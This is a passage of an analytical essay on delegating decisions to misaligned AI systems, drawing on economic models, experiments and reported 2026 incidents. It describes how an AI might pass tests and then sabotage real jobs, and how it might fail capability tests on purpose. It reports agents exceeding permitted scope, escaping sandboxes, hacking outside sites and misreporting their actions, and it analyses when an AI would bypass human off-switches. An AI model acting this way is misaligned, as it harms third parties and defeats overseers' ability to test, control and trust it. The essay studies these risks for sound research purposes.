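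Chen and colleagues show that a principal who can commit to a rule in advance may benefit from deploying a misaligned AI. Suppose good behaviour is worth 1 to her, bad behaviour is worth −1, and R is 3. She promises to deploy any AI that behaves well in nearly three quarters of a large number of tests. A misaligned AI will behave well just often enough to pass, and because it can't tell tests from real use, it will behave well equally often once deployed. She gains about 0.5 on average from deploying it. If she can't make a binding promise, she can do no better than by deploying only aligned systems, because an AI that knew she was eager to deploy it whatever the tests showed would have no reason to behave well.

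Commitment matters even more if the AI remembers its tests. The principal could then choose the number of tests at random to keep the AI unsure whether a job is real, but this works only if she sometimes deploys it without any tests. Without a commitment to do so, she would want to test it first. Once the AI has passed the largest possible number of tests, it also knows that the next job is real.

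### What happens when AI systems recognise tests

These results all assume that the AI can't identify real use, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also states this assumption explicitly. The approach can still work if the AI sees partial clues. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will catch nearly every misaligned AI, provided that any clue it might see in real use also has some chance of appearing in every test. To gain anything from real use, the AI has to misbehave after at least one kind of clue, and that clue will eventually appear in a test.

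Testing fails if the AI can recognize real use from a clue that never appears in tests. Suppose a coding assistant does 10,000 real jobs, and 500 of them give it access to live customer accounts, which the company can't imitate in a test. An assistant that behaved perfectly unless it saw a live account would pass any number of tests and could then sabotage those 500 jobs. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as waiting for a green flag.

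An AI that can recognise many of its tests is less of a problem than one that can be certain it is in real use. If it recognises only a third of its tests, a situation that it doesn't recognise as a test could still be one, so it risks exposure if it misbehaves. But if it recognised every test, it could treat every other situation as real.

In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues cited individual cases of models recognising tests, but described benchmark scores for this ability as not particularly impressive. The UK evaluation described earlier suggests that recognition has become common in at least some settings. Its figures include only recognition that the models put in writing, so they may understate how often it happens. They also don't show whether a model could ever be sure that a job was real. Better tests may restore some of the models' uncertainty about whether they are being tested. Antivirus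 companies have long been in a similar contest, in which viruses check for signs that a computer is a decoy and the companies build more convincing decoys.

An AI may also hide how capable it is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper, studies tests whose results determine what a system may do afterwards. Only a capable system can pass a hard test, but it can also fail on purpose.

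Such tests help when the more capable systems are also the less biased ones. Suppose the shoe-shop owner knows that the more capable budget systems overspend by €10,000 and the less capable ones by €40,000. She can offer a cap of €90,000 to systems that pass a hard test and €60,000 to the rest. The capable systems gain from the higher cap, so they pass the test, and every system ends up with the right cap. If the capable systems were the more biased ones, she would give the lower cap to those that passed, and the capable systems would fail on purpose to get the higher one. Bergemann and colleagues find that testing capability is futile in this second case, and that the designer should set the same limits for every system.

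### Competition among differently misaligned AIs

A user may not need a trustworthy AI if she can consult several that are misaligned in different ways. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition among them can give her nearly the same result as a perfectly aligned adviser. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' objectives, plus or minus a constant, comes close to her own (in mathematical terms, her objective lies near the convex hull of theirs).

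One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective combines the patient's welfare with a bonus for selling its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies and each bonus is 0.2. Averaging the two objectives adds 0.1 to the value of either drug, so the average ranks the two drugs as the doctor would.

The condition is simple in the shoe-shop example because the losses are squared. If one system overspends by €10,000 and another underspends by €20,000, a weighted average of their objectives, with two thirds on the first and one third on the second, has no bias and differs from the owner's objective only by a constant. If every system on the market overspends, no weighting will remove the bias.

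The proof assumes that any one of the AIs could lead the user to her best decision by telling her everything it knows. In equilibrium, no AI can gain by switching to this behaviour. Each AI's payoff is therefore at least what it would be if she made her best decision, and the same is true of any weighted average of their payoffs. One such average equals her own payoff plus a constant, so she also does at least as well as she would with her best decision. She doesn't need to know the weights. If the average matches her objective only to within ε, she can lose up to 2ε.

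That margin matters when the AIs share a bias. Suppose the doctor in the example could also give no drug. Both companies prefer a sale to no sale, so even the best weighting overvalues drugs by 0.1 compared with no treatment. Subtracting 0.05 from everything leaves drugs overvalued by 0.05 and no treatment undervalued by 0.05, and the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.1. Competition stops each company from pushing its own drug too hard, but it may not stop both from encouraging unnecessary treatment.

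Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable averages exist. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of these versions matched the "human" substantially better than any single one did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. The first result is the least surprising, because the prompts were all rewordings of the one given to the "human", so their errors could partly cancel out. The polling result is stronger evidence because that experiment compared real people's opinions with those of different language models.

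An average that works well on past questions may not work well on the decisions that matter. If companies train their systems on similar data and reward similar behaviour, the systems may share a bias that no weighting can remove. The experiment on working hours described earlier gives some hope, since two of its models tended to err in opposite directions. The theory also assumes that the AIs don't collude. Its simplest version assumes that the user knows how each system behaves and responds as well as possible. Collina and colleagues extend the result to users who make mistakes, and to those who compare the systems first and then rely only on the best one.

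In all these versions, the user keeps the decision and the AIs compete to influence it. Bergemann and colleagues consider AIs that make the decisions themselves. They show that a designer who knows enough about how the AIs' biases are related can come close to the best possible outcome by making each AI's reward depend on what another AI does. A developer could try this during training.

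## Do people hand over decisions when the theory says they should?

To apply any rule for delegating, the owner must judge how far her system's choices would differ from her own, and people seem to underestimate the difference. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same situations.

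The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants saw its instructions, which were to act for a busy user but included no information about that user's tastes. Participants earned small amounts of real money. Their own decisions paid tokens worth a tenth of a cent each, and every prediction within 10% of the AI's average answer earned ten cents.

### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

The table shows the averages for seven of the nine decisions.

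| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction of the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would be as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
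| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was close to the average human choice and about 4 to 12 times as far from what GPT-4o actually chose. He et al. call this error anthropomorphic projection. On the first bet, participants expected the AI to be slightly bolder than people, but it was much more cautious.

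But GPT-4o's caution depended on the odds. When the odds barely favoured the player, it bet 12% of its tokens, while people bet 32%. When they clearly favoured the player, it bet 62%, while people bet 46%. A user who concluded from the first bet that the AI was timid would have been wrong about the second.

### Expecting the AI to choose as oneself does

Participants were all predicting the same system's answers, but those who were more generous or more cautious themselves expected the AI to be so too, which He and colleagues call self-projection. A participant who would give away 50 more tokens out of 100 than another predicted, on average, that the AI would give away about 17 more. Across the nine decisions, a difference of 1 between two people's own choices went with a difference of 0.15 to 0.49 in their predictions.

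Participants also predicted how much the AI would give away out of 200 tokens, a decision they had not faced themselves. Those who had been more generous in the other giving tasks again predicted a more generous AI, so they weren't just repeating answers they remembered.

Some of this could be reasonable, because a person's own taste is a clue to what people in general like, and so perhaps to what a chatbot trained on human writing will choose. But the table shows that even the average of 300 people's tastes was a poor guide to GPT-4o's choices.

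Participants who used AI at least two days a week did not project their own tastes significantly less than others did, and their predictions were no more accurate. In September 2025, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth. Projection causes less error in this case because the average person chooses much as the average participant does.

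### How misjudged alignment leads to too much delegation

The experiment measured participants' beliefs but never had them choose whether to let the AI decide for them. He and colleagues use a model to work out how the two errors would affect that choice. In the model, a user can investigate a problem at some cost, act without investigating, or hand it to the AI.

Let b² be the average squared bias of the AI, measured against what the average person would want, and let d be the distance between this user's ideal action and the average person's. The user notices only a fraction r of the bias and believes that the AI shares a fraction ρ of her own peculiarity. If the AI errs upwards as much as downwards across problems, her true expected loss from delegating is

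b² + d²,

but she expects it to be

r²b² + (1 − ρ)²d².

Both errors make delegation look better than it is.

Suppose the shoe-shop owner has ordinary tastes, so d is zero, and her system overspends by €50,000 every week. With r at 0.2, about the highest value in the experiment, she thinks it overspends by only €10,000. She expects to lose 0.010 by letting it decide but loses 0.250, three times as much as she would lose with a flat budget of €50,000. If she capped its spending instead, she would set the cap at €90,000 and still lose 0.142.

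In this model, a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose that r is 0.5 and investigating is too expensive. If the system overspends by €60,000, the owner thinks it overspends by €30,000. That is just above the baseline model's limit of €28,900, so she keeps to her flat budget and loses 0.083. If the vendor then cuts the overspend to €55,000, she thinks it is €27,500 and hands over the decision. She then loses 0.303, because the actual overspend is still well above the limit.

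Unusual tastes can protect a user in the same way. Suppose an AI always does what the average person would want, and ρ is 0.4, near the middle of the experimental estimates. A user whose ideal is 0.45 from the average expects the AI to miss it by 0.27, so she delegates and loses 0.203. A user whose ideal is 0.50 from the average expects a miss of 0.30, so she decides for herself without investigating and loses only 0.083.

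These examples shouldn't be read as forecasts for the agents people use in 2026. GPT-4o is an older model, and it had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers compared the same predictions with three other models, the smaller ones were closer to what people expected. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave more as people expect on average. They think self-projection is more likely to last, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI however good it is. An agent with access to its user's history would have a smaller d, but the user could still overestimate how much of her taste it had learned.

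### What people give up to stay in control

Experiments with human delegates found the opposite tendency. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game that students in Zurich played for real money. A principal and an agent faced 35 face-down cards. One card was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 to the agent, and the other 33 were worth nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the cards. Before either did so, the principal decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give that right irrevocably to the agent.

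In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card was worth 35 points to the principal, so she had little to lose by delegating. She also stood to gain, because an agent with authority investigates harder and she could investigate less herself. A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would have delegated every time, but participants in that role did so in only about 40% of cases.

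The principals' stated beliefs about how hard their agents would work were reasonable, and on those beliefs, delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases. In the model's equilibrium, keeping control reduced expected earnings by 3% in one version and 9% in the other. The actual loss in the first version was more than 3%.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people dislike being overruled. After delegating, a principal sometimes saw the cards and recommended her favourite, but the agent chose his own. At other times she didn't see the cards. The same card earned her the same amount in both cases, but principals were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round if the agent had overruled them. In a further version, a principal who delegated never saw the cards, so the agent couldn't overrule her. Principals then delegated more often, even though delegating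 was less profitable than in the comparison version. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people anticipate regret, because a principal who knows which card she would have picked can see exactly what she lost by delegating.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value control for its own sake. Principals first stated the lowest effort from an agent at which they would delegate a decision. At that effort level, keeping the decision and delegating it were equally attractive, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds. The participants later valued the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. They valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17% more on average, which is how much they had been giving up to keep the decision. At that rate, a manager who brings in €60 per order would let someone else decide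 only if that person brought in at least €70.

### Does the premium apply when the delegate is an AI?

In both of those experiments the delegate was a person. People might mind being overruled by software more or less than being overruled by a colleague, and research on how people treat algorithms points both ways. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews studies in which people rejected an algorithm's advice even though they knew it was more accurate and rejecting it cost them money, and others in which people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. Experts in a field tend to be more reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, which matters for delegation because an organisation will often ask an expert whether to let an AI decide.

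In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competing in a market chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. In one version the algorithm set the price, and in the other it recommended a price that participants could override. In both, prices were significantly lower when participants could choose to use the algorithm than when they had none. Algorithms that help firms collude can push prices up if every firm uses them, so predictions about how AI delegates will affect a market can be wrong if they assume that everyone will delegate.

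Earlier research found that people use a predictive model more willingly if they can make small adjustments to its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared this with showing people how the model works, and concluded that a tangible sense of control may do more than an explanation to overcome their reluctance.

Letting people make small adjustments to a system's decisions need not add much to their losses. Suppose the shoe-shop owner won't let her system set the budget unless she can change its figure by up to €5,000, and suppose her changes are random and average zero. They add at most 0.0025 to her expected loss. Delegating to a system with a bias of €10,000 reduces that loss by 0.073 compared with a flat budget, so she is still much better off delegating with the right to make changes than not delegating at all. The added loss would grow if the system learned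 to anticipate her changes and padded its figures.

Both studies examine willingness to use an algorithm, which depends on both people's taste for control and their doubts about the algorithm's quality. Bartling and colleagues removed those doubts by using gambles with known odds. Their 17% is therefore reasonable only as a starting guess for AI delegates.

### When each error wins

People delegate too little because they value control for its own sake, but they also overestimate how aligned the AI is, which leads them to delegate too much. The second effect is more likely to outweigh the first when the AI is more misaligned. Control is worth roughly the same to the owner whatever her system's bias b, while the part of the loss she overlooks, (1 − r²)b², grows with the square of the bias.

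Suppose giving up control feels to her like an extra loss of 0.02, and she notices half the bias. She knows something about each week's budget, and her own error has a standard deviation of s. The system makes no errors of its own. She should delegate when b is less than s, but she does so only when

(b/2)² + 0.02 < s².

| True bias | She should delegate if her own error is above | She does delegate if her own error is above |
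|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.144 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.173 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.206 |

The two errors cancel out at a bias of about 0.163. Below that, she keeps decisions she should hand over to systems that would serve her well, and above it she hands over decisions she should keep.

The figure of 0.02 is invented, and the two errors come from different experiments with different participants, so the crossing point is only illustrative. The pattern is more robust, because any fixed preference for control combined with any proportional underestimate of the bias will produce it.

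A taste for control should matter most when the owner has formed her own view and will see the AI depart from it, as in the card game. An organisation that wants its managers to delegate could therefore have the AI decide before they look at the case. Overestimated alignment should matter most when investigating is tedious and the owner seldom sees what the AI chose, because little then corrects her estimate. The overconfidence of some language models, described earlier, would add to this error.

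The recruiters who kept overruling a nearly perfect AI seem to have valued control too highly, but they may instead have been overconfident in their own judgement, which was the explanation given for similar behaviour in the fact-checking experiment. Seeing a record of past results might cure overconfidence. It might not help people who value control for its own sake, since the principals in Fehr and colleagues' study held on to their authority even though their beliefs were sound.

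### Delegating what one would rather not do oneself

People may delegate even to an agent that knows nothing they don't, because delegating lets them benefit from something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. The true total was 35 cents, so reporting ten sixes earned an extra 25 cents.

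In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to instruct a machine to report them. The second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. Honesty rates were similar in both studies.

| Who reports, and how the participant gives instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reports each roll | 95% |
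| A machine follows explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| A machine learns from a set of examples that the participant picks | About 50% |
| A machine pursues a goal set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly a person has to ask for the lie. A participant who writes rules must tell the machine to report a 2 as a 6, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

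Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% figure. Random choice can't explain everything, because the main results also held when measured by how far the reports exceeded the true rolls. But the drop from 50% to 15% partly reflects a stricter test, since the examples offered only three choices.

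The machines in these two studies were simple algorithms that the researchers wrote. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A fourth study used a tax task in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

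The agents differed far more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on the three newer models.

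These results show a gap in the baseline model, which counts only the principal's losses. A machine that cheats on request is perfectly aligned with a principal who wants to cheat, so by the ally principle she should give it more discretion, even though whoever pays for the false reports bears the loss. Köbis and colleagues also let people choose agents by their past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one when it was a machine.

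Delegation can also make people behave better towards others. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that someone who instructs an agent in advance can't back out partway through. In the die task, people had nothing to gain from committing in advance and no group to let down.

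When participants in the second die study could choose whether to delegate, about half did, whichever kind of instruction they had to give. After the third and fourth studies, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. They could already see the rolls, so an honest machine could save them a little effort but couldn't report more accurately. Their answer therefore doesn't show that they were too attached to control. The preference for doing the task themselves was strongest among honest participants, so people who delegate such tasks voluntarily may be less honest than average.

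For an organisation using capable agents in 2026, the findings about people probably hold up better than the compliance rates, which come from models that their developers have since replaced. Even so, behaviour with 25 cents at stake is weak evidence of what a manager would do for a large bonus or under the threat of an audit. Instructions to current agents can resemble either the dial or the explicit rules. A manager can tell an agent to "raise revenue this quarter", which sets a goal and leaves the method open, or she can list the permitted discounts, which requires her to decide what she is willing to put in writing.

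## Do AI systems behave like the agents in these models?

In most of the models so far, the agent chooses only from its delegation set, accepts being overruled, and has a steady bias that the principal knows. Events and experiments in 2026 cast doubt on all of these assumptions, though some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### AI agents that went beyond what they were allowed to do

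In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a trading app in a test environment and ran short of test tokens, which have no real value. It used a stranger's tokens without permission. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese account of OpenAI's incident report, the model considered in its reasoning whether this was unethical and concluded that the tokens were worthless and seemed abandoned. Its final report did not mention the episode. OpenAI discovered what had happened only on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to old records. The company concluded that a model can judge an action to be nearly harmless and then treat that judgement as permission.

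In the baseline model, an agent that can't take its ideal action chooses the nearest permitted one. Here, that would have meant stopping and reporting that the tokens had run out.

Other cases involved outside organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents searching US government websites over the summer also took actions nobody had requested. In one case, they copied public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. On 20 September, an agent that should have been working offline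 reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that the number OpenAI had made public was 27. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. We can't turn the figure of 80 into a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

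The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests, in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for reasons such as that it seemed harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This closely resembles the June case. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that they were simulations, so the 29.2% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

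On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

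By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In mid-November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI would let four outside research groups examine its internal systems, and that the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra was uncertain.

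### What happens to a cap that the system may breach

Suppose the shoe-shop owner's system ignores its cap in a fraction q of the weeks when the cap should bind, and spends its own ideal amount. Her best cap is still 1 − b, because the breaches reduce the benefit of every possible cap by the same proportion. Her expected loss becomes

b² − (1 − q)(4b³/3).

With a bias of 0.1, her loss would rise only from 0.009 to 0.010 even if the system ignored the cap every time. With a bias of 0.4, delegation is worthwhile only because of the cap, and she should go back to a flat budget if the system ignores the cap more than about 10% of the time.

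Breaches may not be random, though. In the June case, the model used someone else's tokens after failing to get any by permitted means. Suppose the budget system stays within its cap unless the cap is more than €10,000 below the budget it would otherwise set. With a bias of €10,000 and a cap of €90,000, it breaches the cap whenever the right budget is above €90,000, which happens one week in ten. If she raises the cap to €100,000, the breaches stop and her expected loss stays the same, at 0.0093. In general, if the system stays within its cap for shortfalls of up to k, and k is less than 2b, the cap should be 1 + b − k, and a tighter cap only produces more breaches.

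The case for a looser cap is stronger if a breach itself does harm. Suppose the system ignores a €90,000 cap in a tenth of the weeks when the cap binds, and gets the extra money by raiding another department's account. The cap reduces the owner's average loss by 0.0012 a week, and the system breaches it about one week in 50. If each breach does more harm than missing the right budget by €24,500, the owner would do better with no cap.

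She could also put only €90,000 in the account, so that the limit holds even if the system disobeys. OpenAI did something similar when it cut its models off from the internet. But the agents in July and September got out through flaws in barriers meant to contain them, so a technical limit can fail too.

An owner who counts only her own losses will ignore harm to outsiders, such as the harm to Hugging Face. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. They argue that social alignment will generally require outside intervention. California is asking for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would make the operator pay for some of the harm.

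### Will an AI let a human overrule it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can take an action worth U to a human. Only she knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. As in the assistance game, the robot's payoff is the same as hers.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If it acts at once, the average payoff is 0. If it waits, the human will allow the action only when U is positive, so the average payoff is 1/4. The robot therefore waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice if the human never makes a mistake and the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

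Their robot has no bias, but the calculation is easy to extend to one that does. Suppose the AI's payoff is U + b when the action goes ahead and 0 when it doesn't. Acting at once then gives it b on average. If it waits, she allows the action half the time, and in those cases the AI gets an average of ½ + b. Waiting is therefore worth ¼ + b/2, which is more than b only if

b < ½.

A negative b means the AI is biased against acting, and if b is −½ or lower, it switches itself off without asking her. The AI therefore leaves the final decision to her only when b is between −½ and ½. Outside that range, her average payoff falls from ¼ to 0.

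An AI with a positive bias prefers waiting to acting as long as the bias is smaller than the average harm the human would prevent by stopping it, no matter how often she would stop it. In the example, harmful actions do between 0 and 1 unit of harm, so the average is ½. An AI that saw a 1% chance of doing 10 units of harm would wait even with a bias of 5, because waiting would lose it nothing in the other 99% of cases.

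The limit of ½ drops quickly when the assumptions change.

| Situation | Largest bias at which the AI still waits |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 |
| The human makes the wrong choice one time in five | 0.3 |
| Waiting costs the AI 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The AI knows that U is between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.1 |

The third row matters for agents trained to finish tasks quickly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that even the original results for an unbiased robot hold only if getting human feedback carries no penalty.

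Human error can give even an unbiased robot a reason not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

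The last row of the table suggests that designers could make an AI more willing to wait by making it less sure of what people want. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The 2026 cases fit a model in which agents sometimes act without asking. They are weaker evidence that agents resist being switched off, because none of these press accounts describes an agent preventing people from stopping it. According to California's complaint, the run in the September training incident continued until human reviewers intervened.

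### What it costs to be asked every time

An AI that acts without asking is not necessarily misaligned. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Only she knows which of two operating systems her computer has, and only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the human and the AI both get the same payoff if the code runs.

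| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she should approve only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest possible, if the AI asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system immediately, since that can do little damage.

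Being asked every time therefore lowers her payoff by 0.75, but it protects her against an AI that would abuse the freedom to act. Suppose a misaligned AI would run all code without asking, giving her an average payoff of 0.5. She should let her AI skip asking about old code only if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it will still ask about new code.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. The June model didn't know everything the tokens' owner knew. It could judge that the tokens had no market value, but only the owner could say whether it was allowed to use them. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make it optimal for the AI to defer to her less often.

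*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order in a series with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human wants and acts on that estimate. If the human never gives a wrong order, the best robot always obeys, but if she sometimes does, it serves her better by disobeying some orders. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is largest with people who make the most mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

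This assumes that the robot has a complete list of the things the shoe-shop owner might care about. Suppose she cuts advertising every December because her staff can't serve any more customers. A system that assumed she cared only about sales and profit would treat the cuts as mistakes and might overrule them. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and too much when the model includes irrelevant things. They show that a robot using one common estimation method should nearly always obey the first order, so if it is about to disobey that order, its model has probably left something out. They advise erring on the side of obedience until such models are more reliable.

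### Shopping agents whose bias depends on the user

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as personal shopping agents in about 325,000 experiments. For each request, an agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes. The 32 invented users made the same requests, but their profiles and emails suggested that half were wealthy and half were in financial trouble.

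Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every type of purchase for which they gave enough usable answers. The table shows the average price difference for five of the 13.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

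These differences aren't necessarily bias, because wealthy travellers may want more comfortable seats. The evidence is clearer for users who asked for the cheapest flight, because they had said what they wanted. For them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 if they were wealthy and $128 if they weren't. The difference was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude had the largest differences overall.

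The bias also depended on what the agent could read. With access to only two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights $175 more expensive for wealthy users. With the whole inbox, the difference was $91, perhaps because other emails diluted the financial ones. Blocking all financial information nearly eliminated the differences in flight prices. Blocking information about employment increased the difference in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations from $122 to $171 a month, possibly because the model then relied more on the financial information that remained.

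A principal facing an agent like this can't just plug its average bias into the formula for the best cap. If the bias varies independently of the right budget, the same reasoning as before gives

c = 1 − √(average of b²).

Suppose the shoe-shop owner's system overspends by €20,000 in half the weeks and not at all in the others. Its average bias is still €10,000, but her best cap falls from €90,000 to about €85,900, and her expected loss rises from 0.009 to 0.015.

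Priyanshu and colleagues also gave the agents a maximum price that excluded three quarters of the options. For most of the capable models, the difference in price between what they chose for wealthy and poor users almost disappeared. This is partly because prices can't differ much within a narrow range. But the numerical limit also left less room for interpretation than the word "cheapest" did, which supports the theory's emphasis on limiting actions.

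Consulting several agents would probably not have helped these users much, because GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to steer the same users towards expensive options, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. No weighting of the agents' objectives can remove a bias they share.

The study is a limited measure of real shopping because its users were clearly rich or poor, each made a single request, and nobody bought anything. The researchers also left out some results because the models invented options or prices.

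### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with this user's income. If so, the instruction had a gap, and the agent filled it differently than the user would have.

Economists call a contract with gaps like this incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's reward function to such a contract. They point out that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A contractor hired to finish an app knows that he may not pay for it from a stranger's wallet, even if his contract doesn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI that can fill gaps the way people do.

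This suggests a different pattern of bias from the baseline model's. An AI with an incomplete objective may do exactly what its owner wants in the situations its developers foresaw and go badly wrong in others. Suppose a budget system is right in 95 weeks out of 100 and overspends by €40,000 in the other five. Its average bias is only €2,000, but the best cap under the formula above is about €91,100, almost as low as for a system that overspends by €10,000 every week. An owner who watched it for a few ordinary weeks would see no reason for a cap.

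Incomplete instructions can explain why an agent does something nobody had thought to forbid, but they don't account for all of the Astra results. In some of the UK tests, the instructions covered such cases by stating that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, and Astra sometimes carried out attacks anyway.

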